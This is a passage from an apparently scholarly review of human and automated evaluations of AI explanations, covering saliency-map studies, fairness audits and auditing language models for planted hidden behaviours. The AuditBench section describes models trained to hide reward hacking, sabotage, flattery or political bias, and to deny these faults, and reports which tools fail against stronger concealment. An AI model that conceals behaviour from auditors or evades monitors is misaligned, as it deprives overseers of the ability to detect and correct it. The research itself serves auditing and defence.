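In two other studies, participants were asked whether they would recommend a classifier, not what its bias was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had 54 people play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a classifier's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map tested were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Classifiers trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, mostly because people could see that the answers were wrong.

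The team concluded that people did not convincingly reject the biased classifier. Yet with two of the three kinds of map, they rated it two points below the sound one, a sizeable difference. Everyone saw maps as well as answers, so it isn't clear how much the maps contributed.

The 2022 study added a control group that saw no explanations. One group saw saliency maps, another saw scores for concepts chosen beforehand, and a third saw the training images that had most influenced an answer. The team told only some of the 200 participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows median recommendations.

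| Explanation | Not told: clean | Not told: biased | Told: clean | Told: biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that without a warning, nobody conclusively rejected the biased models, and that with a warning, only the group with concept scores did. But in that group the warning also lowered the rating of the clean model by a point. The gap between clean and biased models was one point with or without the warning, so the warning may have made people rate models lower without helping them tell biased models from clean ones. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did.

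A recommendation is also a poor measure of whether someone has found a bias. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Others may reject a model for reasons unrelated to the planted signal. Asking people what the model relies on avoids both problems.

### Unfair predictions about people

More recent studies concern models that treat social groups differently. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined models that classify online comments as toxic or not. To measure how unfair a single prediction was, they swapped the words for one group with those for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the model's predicted probability changed. They then checked whether feature attributions gave the group words more weight in the predictions that changed most.

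For racial bias in BERT, an older language model, the correlation between weight and unfairness ranged from 0.06 to 0.66, depending on the explanation method. Faithfulness poorly predicted which methods would do well. The most faithful method by two standard tests reached a correlation of only 0.40.

In a small audit, six people read 48 comments with explanations from six methods and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured unfairness ranged from −0.078 to 0.433, depending on the method. The method with the highest correlation removed each word in turn and showed how much the output changed. When the display also showed the direction of each change, the correlation fell to 0.342. The method that people found easiest to interpret had a correlation of 0.123.

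With so few comments, a correlation of 0.43 could easily be 0.2 or 0.6 in a larger sample. The audit again tests whether people can recognize a bias, since the raters knew they were looking for racial bias. They never rated bias without seeing an explanation, so they might have done as well by reading the comments alone.

Wang and colleagues found no explanation method that consistently matched the swap test at choosing the fairest of several models when the test was run on a few hundred held-out comments. The swap test had an advantage because the team also used it to define the right answer. But both approaches require a list of group words, and the swap test often takes less computation, so an auditor who has the list may as well run the swap test directly.

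An explanation can also make a bias harder to see. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone (94.8%). Each of 83 online participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions, and judged whether each would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw charts of the candidate's scores and the real results of similar candidates as well. All this information was true, but it didn't show what the model based its predictions on.

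People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least material did. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other two groups. Only three people in the whole study named even part of what the model relied on.

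Correll and colleagues chose the extra material to mislead and left out anything that would have exposed the model, such as the importance of each feature. The result is therefore a warning about selective explanations and doesn't show that ordinary ones hide discrimination. The study also had no fair model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the extra material made people worse at telling fair models from unfair ones or more willing to approve any model. The second would be the reverse of heatmap A's effect.

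### Automated searches as the method to beat

Software can now search for possible biases, so an auditor doesn't have to find them by looking at explanations one at a time. Explanations therefore have to work better than these searches, as well as the simple checks described earlier.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for biases in an image classifier's internal activity. The software breaks this activity into about ten concepts per class. For images that the classifier got wrong, it then calculates which small change in activity would correct each error. Suppose a classifier uses water in the background to recognise waterbirds. Adding the water concept would correct its answer for a waterbird on land, and removing the concept would correct its answer for a land bird on water. The software flags concepts that often show this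 pattern. It needs correct answers for the test images, but users don't have to suggest possible biases beforehand.

On photographs of birds with a planted link between bird and background, flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for the others. Switching off the top concepts improved accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points on the group with the lowest accuracy. The search did less well on photographs of faces with a planted link between blond hair and gender, where the corresponding correlations were 0.16 and 0.12. On clean classifiers of coloured digits, no concept scored above 0.7, but the threshold for a flag is 0.55, so some concepts could still have been wrongly flagged.

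*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases using only a model's inputs and outputs. It studies models that rank images by how well each image matches a phrase. One program writes a caption for every image, and another lists the things each caption mentions. The method then compares how often each thing appears in the top-ranked images and in the whole set. For one model, smiling faces were over-represented among the best matches for "good". The method recovered planted biases, and 14 of 15 associations found in one set of faces had the same direction in another set.

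The captions can be inaccurate without spoiling the result. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

Suppose the captioner mentions 60% of real smiles and invents smiles in 10% of other images. If smiles are 20 percentage points more common in the top-ranked images than elsewhere, the captions will show a difference of 10 points, which is too small but in the right direction. This assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. The method also detects only things that captions mention, so it would probably find a hospital label and miss a blurred background.

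Other systems also write up their findings. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a language-model agent that proposes a bias, such as a preference for white dogs, runs experiments on the classifier and revises its hypothesis. The paper's benchmark of 130 models with 18 types of planted dependency would also suit a study with human auditors. *DEXTER* (2025) generates written bias reports. In its evaluation, 100 online workers rated how well each report reflected the presence or absence of gender bias in classifiers trained with and without it. This tests whether readers recognise a bias that the report may already state. A further study would have to test whether auditors reach better verdicts with the report.

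An obvious experiment would give one group of auditors only the outputs, a second group the outputs and explanations, and a third the outputs and the search's list of suspects, with the same time limit for all. The list could cause the same error as heatmap A, because auditors may report whatever is on it. Testing them on clean networks for which the search still lists suspects would show how often they do this.

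## Testing whether auditors can find hidden behaviour in a language model

An auditor can list many of the shortcuts an X-ray classifier might use, but a chatbot can go wrong in too many ways to list. It might flatter its users, invent sources, or favour one country's interests only when the conversation turns to foreign policy. The auditor can ask the chatbot about its faults, but the answers come from the same model she is investigating, which may have learned to deny those faults.

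As with classifiers, researchers plant a known behaviour in the model and compare how often auditors with different tools can name it. They usually also train the model not to admit to the behaviour. The auditors know there is something to find but have no list of candidates, so the test measures whether they can discover the behaviour rather than just recognise it.

### Human auditors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring highly in training in ways the designers did not intend. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. A single motive explained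 all these habits, and an auditor succeeds by naming it.

Three successes in four attempts show that people can uncover an objective that a model has been trained to conceal. Four attempts are too few to compare tools, though, because the true success rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

An audit can also go wrong by flagging a benign model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified the three that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs were easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide their behaviour. Two benign models are also too few to tell us much about false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly flags half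 of all benign models has a one-in-four chance of flagging neither.

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the challenge from the four-team audit to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent could uncover the hidden goal, and researchers could run it as often as they liked, but they still had only one hidden goal to test it on.

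### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models in AuditBench from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, making four versions for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain settings. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

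The four versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how thoroughly it learned to conceal it. Half of the models learned from conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, and the other half from documents describing fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed it. To teach concealment, the team trained some models to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The rest received stronger training that also penalized confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any concealment training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on 51%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

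The team checked that every model displayed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did. They also looked for unintended faults and found one. In the first batch, many models with the stronger concealment training continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they checked, and they traced it to an error in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An evaluator who skips this check may be testing whether auditors can ignore an accidental fault.

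The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model and write the target's instructions. In most conditions it also has one of 12 further tools:

- Three black-box tools get text from the model in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With text completion, it continues a piece of text outside any conversation.
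- Three bulk tools (Sheshadri and colleagues call them "scaffolded") do the same on a larger scale. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent gets all the results at once.
- Petri, a separate auditing program, supplies summaries and transcripts of 50 conversations it has held with the model.
- Five tools use the model's internal activity. One lists sparse-autoencoder features. The "logit lens" shows which words the model would predict partway through its calculation, and an "activation oracle" is a language model trained to describe such activity in words. Two steering tools alter the activity to push the model towards honesty or towards confession.

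After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent submits ten guesses. Another language model decides whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The agent audits each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion in bulk | 58.0% |
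| User sampling in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool, bulk text completion, worked much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Since its overall average was 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on conversation-trained models. On the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat.

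A likely reason is that text completion resembles how the document-trained models learned. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own odd behaviour may produce similar text when it continues a passage. An auditor who doesn't know where a fault came from can't rely on text completion to reveal it.

The bulk tools could also return many more answers. One call could return 100, and the 25,000-token limit did not count tool output. None of the 13 conditions offered ordinary chat in bulk, so the study can't separate the value of sampling in an unusual way from the value of seeing many more answers.

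The tools that use internal activity helped with only one kind of model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of the five internal tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

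Across all 56 models, these differences almost cancel out. Steering towards honesty caused much of the drop in performance, and the other four tools averaged about three points better than chat.

The team adjusted its tools on 12 models, all with the milder concealment training, and counted those models in the final scores. This may have raised the scores of the tools in the top two rows, but it can't explain the whole pattern, since half of the 12 were trained on conversations and the tools made almost no difference there. The agent also could not choose the prompts for three of the internal tools. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always returned results for the same 50 general prompts, whereas the agent could give the bulk tools a hint about what to look for. An auditor who could examine the model's activity during a conversation of her choice might learn more.

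### When sparse-autoencoder features helped

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained version with milder concealment training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had sparse-autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

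A difference of 1 against 8 is unlikely to be luck, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and the model was one of the 12 they had used to adjust the tools. Other tools also did better on it. Audits succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle, and 15 times each with prefilling and with bulk text completion. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four kinds of model.

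None of the internal tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely succeeded without bulk user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages. With it, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the milder concealment training. In the sampled messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and saw that the model treated them differently.

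### Why true evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without having an agent investigate. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and immediately made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that had been told the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's audits, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap. In Guo and colleagues' audit for toxic training data, the simulated auditor similarly gained less from the features than it could have.

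Part of the gap arises because the agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion one input at a time, the agent never tried it, so even a perfect tool could have changed the outcome of only a third of them. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The bulk tools largely avoid this problem because they generate varied inputs automatically.

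A tool can also distract the agent from something that was working. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those audits, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the model chances to commit sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours are related to sabotage. The agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits with Petri, compared with 60 of 64 without it. Petri did help the agent find a tendency to agree with mistaken users, raising detection from 17 audits to 41. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it made models admit to faults they did not have and the agent spent its time following up the false confessions.

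Even when the agent sees good evidence, it may not form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The agent saw a sparse-autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried the kind of problem on which the model cheats. Another model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

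The judge already knew the planted behaviour and only had to recognise that the evidence was relevant, so a tool can score well with that judge and still seldom help auditors discover the behaviour.

Each cause of the gap has a different remedy, so in each audit an evaluator should record whether the auditor used the tool, whether the tool's output contained real evidence, and whether the auditor then tested the right idea. Better instructions or automation may be enough if most failures occur because auditors don't use the tool. If most occur because auditors see real evidence but don't test the right idea, the tool may need to present its findings differently, or the auditors may need more skill.

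### What a score on planted behaviours is worth

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, and some auditing methods exploit this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such trace, and there may be no version of the model without the fault to compare with. However, training a model to deny a planted behaviour makes it harder to find, while a natural fault may come with no such training, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

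Allowing ten guesses is generous. The 14 behaviours include flattery and excessive agreement, which are well-known faults of chatbots. An agent that always included both in its ten guesses would succeed on 8 of the 56 models, or 14%, without asking any questions. In practice, someone would also have to follow up the other nine guesses. An evaluator could instead score only the agent's first choice, or ask for a probability with each guess and apply a proper scoring rule.

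All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so its success rates count hits but not false alarms. The evaluator could also run the agent on the original Llama, count how often the agent's ten guesses happen to match each planted behaviour, and subtract that rate from the score. However, a wrong guess is not always a false alarm, because Llama has faults of its own and the agent gets no credit for finding them.

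The results are also less certain than 896 audits per set of tools might suggest, because they cover only 14 behaviours.

Finally, the ranking of tools depends partly on the auditor, which was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model ignored text completion in two-thirds of audits. A person or a stronger model might not have done so, and might have seen at once what a feature about programming formats suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may depend less on how a tool presents its results. AuditBench had no human auditors for comparison.

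### Turning internal activity into text

If auditors fail because they can't interpret a tool's output, one response is to build tools that produce plain sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two extra copies of the target model. One copy turns a piece of the target's internal activity into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

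Accurate reconstruction is a proxy measure, so the team also tested the tool on the model from the four-team audit. Anthropic reports that AI agents with the tool named the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The agents still failed in most attempts, but they had no access to the training data that caused the behaviour. Earlier tools had succeeded at this task by helping auditors trace the odd habits to that data, which may not be possible with a fault that arises naturally.

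The tool has also helped researchers find the cause of an already obvious fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led researchers to training data in which only the questions had been translated into English.

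These texts usually get the general theme of a conversation right, but they sometimes mention details that were not in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for several neighbouring words. An auditor can reread the conversation to check claims about it, but cannot directly check claims about what the model was "thinking". For example, the texts indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The team checked this measure indirectly and found that it fell when they made the tests more realistic.

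Anthropic now uses tools of this kind for monitoring as well as for audits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more misbehaviour. Tools that translate internal activity into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

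Monitoring is a harder test of such texts than an auditing game, because misbehaviour is rare and false alarms matter more. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 conversations involve misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. A reviewer must then sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the 9 real cases. To justify the monitor's texts, an evaluator would have to show that reviewers sort the flagged conversations better with the texts than without them.

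## Testing understanding by asking people to predict a classifier

Staff at the hospital about to install the pneumonia network want to know what it will output for next month's scans, rather than to find a hidden fault. A staff member who knows that the referral hospital's label raises the network's score can predict the output for a scan she has never seen, even a healthy patient's scan that the network will get wrong. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs. An explanation that teaches people the model's rule should therefore make their predictions more accurate.

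### Forward and counterfactual prediction

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of prediction to test five explanation methods. One of their classifiers predicted whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The classifier was right on half of the cases, so students could not succeed by always giving the true answer.

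The classifier classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME had identified "funny" and "moment" as the positive words, so a student could infer that the output would stay positive. Another method, Anchor, finds words that almost guarantee the output when they are present. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", it found only "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word, so the explanation no longer applied and students could not use it to predict that the output would turn negative.

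Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose by 10 points with a network that classifies each input by its similarity to typical examples and shows the closest one. No other gain was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, about one of which would be significant by chance alone. But with only 32 students and margins of error of around ten points, they could easily have missed a useful effect. Students answered every question twice, always with explanations the second time, so practice could have produced some of the gains. Its effect was probably small, though, because several methods showed no gain at all.

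Hase and Bansal hid the explanations during the forward test so that students could not read the answer from them. LIME's display, for example, includes the classifier's predicted probability. Hiding the explanations means the test partly measures memory, and some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. In the counterfactual test, explanations can stay on the screen because they describe the original input, while students are asked about an edited version.

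Researchers still use both kinds of test. In the counterfactual task in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants change one attribute themselves so that the AI gives a different answer. This is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, but Hase and Bansal found large tests easier to run when people only had to judge an edit.

### Three classifiers and six kinds of saliency map

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger forward test and put each person in only one condition, which removes the effect of practice from the comparison. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per condition for each of three classifiers:

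- Wolves and huskies: the network relied on the background, like the one in the original LIME experiment.
- Leaves: the network told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Foxes: a standard network, trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the pictures in the study were ones it got wrong.

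Each person completed three rounds, in which they studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Six groups saw a saliency map with each training image, and each group's maps came from a different method. A seventh group saw no explanation, and an eighth saw uninformative control maps of what stands out to the eye. Nobody saw maps during the test, but people could look back at the training images, so they had less to remember than Hase and Bansal's students.

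The team scores an explanation by the ratio of two accuracies:

Utility = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's output for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on K images with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on the same images without them. The correct label of the image doesn't enter the formula. To get one score for all three rounds, we can average the accuracies before dividing. On wolves and huskies, people with Grad-CAM were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three rounds, and people without explanations 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%:

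(77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1) / (55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9) = 247.4 / 184.8 ≈ 1.34

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

| Shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
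| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on wolves and huskies, as were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

Plain gradients were the least useful method for wolves and huskies but among the best for leaves. The team suggests that this depends on the size of the features. Plain gradients produce scattered dots, which can trace a leaf's veins but make a patch of snow look like noise. Grad-CAM's coarse grid suits the snow but blurs the veins. On wolves and huskies, people shown plain gradients did slightly worse than people without explanations after five training images (53.9% against 55.7%) but ten points better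 after 15 (73.3% against 62.9%), so a longer study might have ranked the methods differently.

The control map produced no clear gain with any of the three classifiers. The control group's results differed from those of the group without explanations by −3.0, +1.6 and −3.8 points. With about 630 predictions per group, chance could easily produce differences of this size, so they are weak support for Colin and colleagues' stronger claim that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

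Ratios are also hard to compare across classifiers. Perfect predictions would give a utility of 1.62 on wolves and huskies but only 1.33 on leaves, where people did better without help. Plain gradients' utility of 1.13 on leaves is therefore 39% of the possible improvement, but the same score on wolves and huskies would be about 21%. Reporting the two accuracies avoids this problem.

### Showing where the network looks but not what it sees

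Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because a saliency map shows which part of an image the network uses, but not which feature of that part matters. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the network is responding to their shape, size or colour. For the wolves and huskies, a highlighted background is enough because anyone can see that it is snow.

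To test this idea, the team cut out the regions that each map highlighted and used software to measure how similar they looked in the two classes. The regions were generally more similar for the fox classifier than for the other two, and the team suggests that maps stop helping above some level of similarity. That doesn't fit one of their own results. People predicted the leaf network significantly better with Integrated Gradients, even though the regions it highlighted on leaves were at least as similar as those that any method highlighted on foxes.

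A more direct test is to give people the missing information. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that breaks a network's internal activity into concepts and shows each one using image pieces that strongly activate it and a map of where it occurs. When a network mistook a photograph of an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski trousers to shovel snow.

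The team ran CRAFT through the same three tests. Accuracy rose to 94.5% on wolves and huskies and 86.1% on leaves, higher than with any of the saliency maps. On foxes it was 52.2%, almost eight points lower than without explanations. The no-explanation results come from the earlier study, so differences between the two sets of participants may have affected the comparison. Even so, the "where but not what" account was meant to explain the fox results, and adding the "what" didn't improve them.

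CRAFT may have identified the wrong concepts, or shown them in a way that people couldn't use. The task may also be the problem, because nobody has shown that 15 images contain enough information to predict which fox the network will identify in a new image. If software that learned from the same images and outputs couldn't make that prediction either, we could learn little about explanations from the result.

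### Whether more faithful explanations are more useful

Colin and colleagues also asked whether the maps failed on foxes because they were unfaithful. The maps were about as faithful on foxes as on the other images, as measured by a deletion test. Among the methods that helped people with wolves and leaves, the more faithful ones were, if anything, less useful.

They warn that concentrating on faithfulness may make explanations less useful, but their data are too limited to show this. Each classifier provides only six data points, one per method, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The methods also differ in many ways besides faithfulness, such as how coarse their maps are. The results do show that a better faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that people will learn more from a map.

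*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports an experiment that varied only the accuracy of the explanation. Its 200 participants saw line graphs with random ups and downs. One peak or valley in each graph determined its class. A heatmap highlighted a stretch of the line that overlapped completely or only partly with that peak or valley, depending on the participant's group. Participants predicted the output of a supposed AI, which always classified the graphs correctly, for 20 practice graphs with feedback and 20 test graphs without it. The heatmap could stay visible during the test because it showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley.

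| Overlap with the part that mattered | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. So faithfulness did matter. With 70% overlap, most of the highlight was still in the right place, but nobody got more than 75% of the test graphs right. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor maps misled people or just failed to help.

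The averages also don't show how sharply people's scores were split. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the test graphs right, while many others did little better than guessing. Less accurate maps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. For a hospital that needs a few staff who can predict its network reliably, the share of people who reach a useful level may matter more than the average.

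These results are compatible with those of Colin and colleagues. A map that points to the wrong place teaches people little, but among roughly correct maps, readability may matter more than small differences in faithfulness. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and a third method in a study of 166 people. Which method came out best depended on whether the methods were judged by people's ratings, people's performance or mathematical scores such as faithfulness. An evaluator can reasonably use a faithfulness test to discard bad maps, but needs a test with people to choose among the rest. Even discarding maps requires some care. The line-graph experiment measured overlap with a known region, but for a real network nobody knows the right region, and a deletion test is only an indirect substitute.

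When an explanation is a simplified model of the AI, an evaluator can check more directly whether it has misled people. *Rules or Weights?* distinguishes predictions that match the AI from predictions that match the simplified model. If people's answers match the simplified model but not the AI, they have understood the explanation, and the error comes from the explanation.

### Saliency maps for choosing between models

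Engineers might use saliency maps to choose which of two models to deploy, or to predict how a model will respond to poor images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested both uses with 43 people who had some machine learning experience. In one task, participants judged which of two models would be better at detecting trains and buses, mostly on particular images. The team had trained one of the models on wrongly labelled images, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output.

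Some groups saw maps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw "oracle" maps, which the team drew using simple rules that pointed towards the right answer. These maps show roughly how much an ideal saliency map could help. For each kind of map, one group saw it only with the practice examples, and another also saw it with the test questions.

| Maps | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
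|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a significant difference after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. But each group had only about six people, and most margins of error were around ten points, so large benefits are still possible. When people were choosing a model for a particular image, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always revealed the answer. Yet the group that saw these maps during the test got only 75.6% of the questions right, which suggests that some people hadn't learned how to read them.

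Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models, and concluded that explanations made the descriptions more accurate. Their evidence comes mainly from the first task, where 5 of 12 people with oracle maps mentioned the confusion over cars, compared with 1 of 6 without maps. If the maps had no effect, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about three times in ten. Only 3 of the 24 people with real saliency maps mentioned the confusion. In the blur task, maps seem to have made descriptions worse. The main pattern was that blurring did not change the output when the model had detected no train or bus. Five of the 6 people without maps noticed this, compared with 4 of 12 with oracle maps and 3 of 24 with real ones. Some people with Grad-CAM instead proposed elaborate theories, such as that the model performed poorly on vehicles at certain angles.

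### Whether good predictions show understanding

People can use a light switch without understanding electricity. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) uses this example to distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to operate something, from structural understanding of how and why it works. On this view, someone who can reproduce a model's outputs may not understand the model. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, similarly distinguishes "knowing how" to do something from "knowing that" something is the case.

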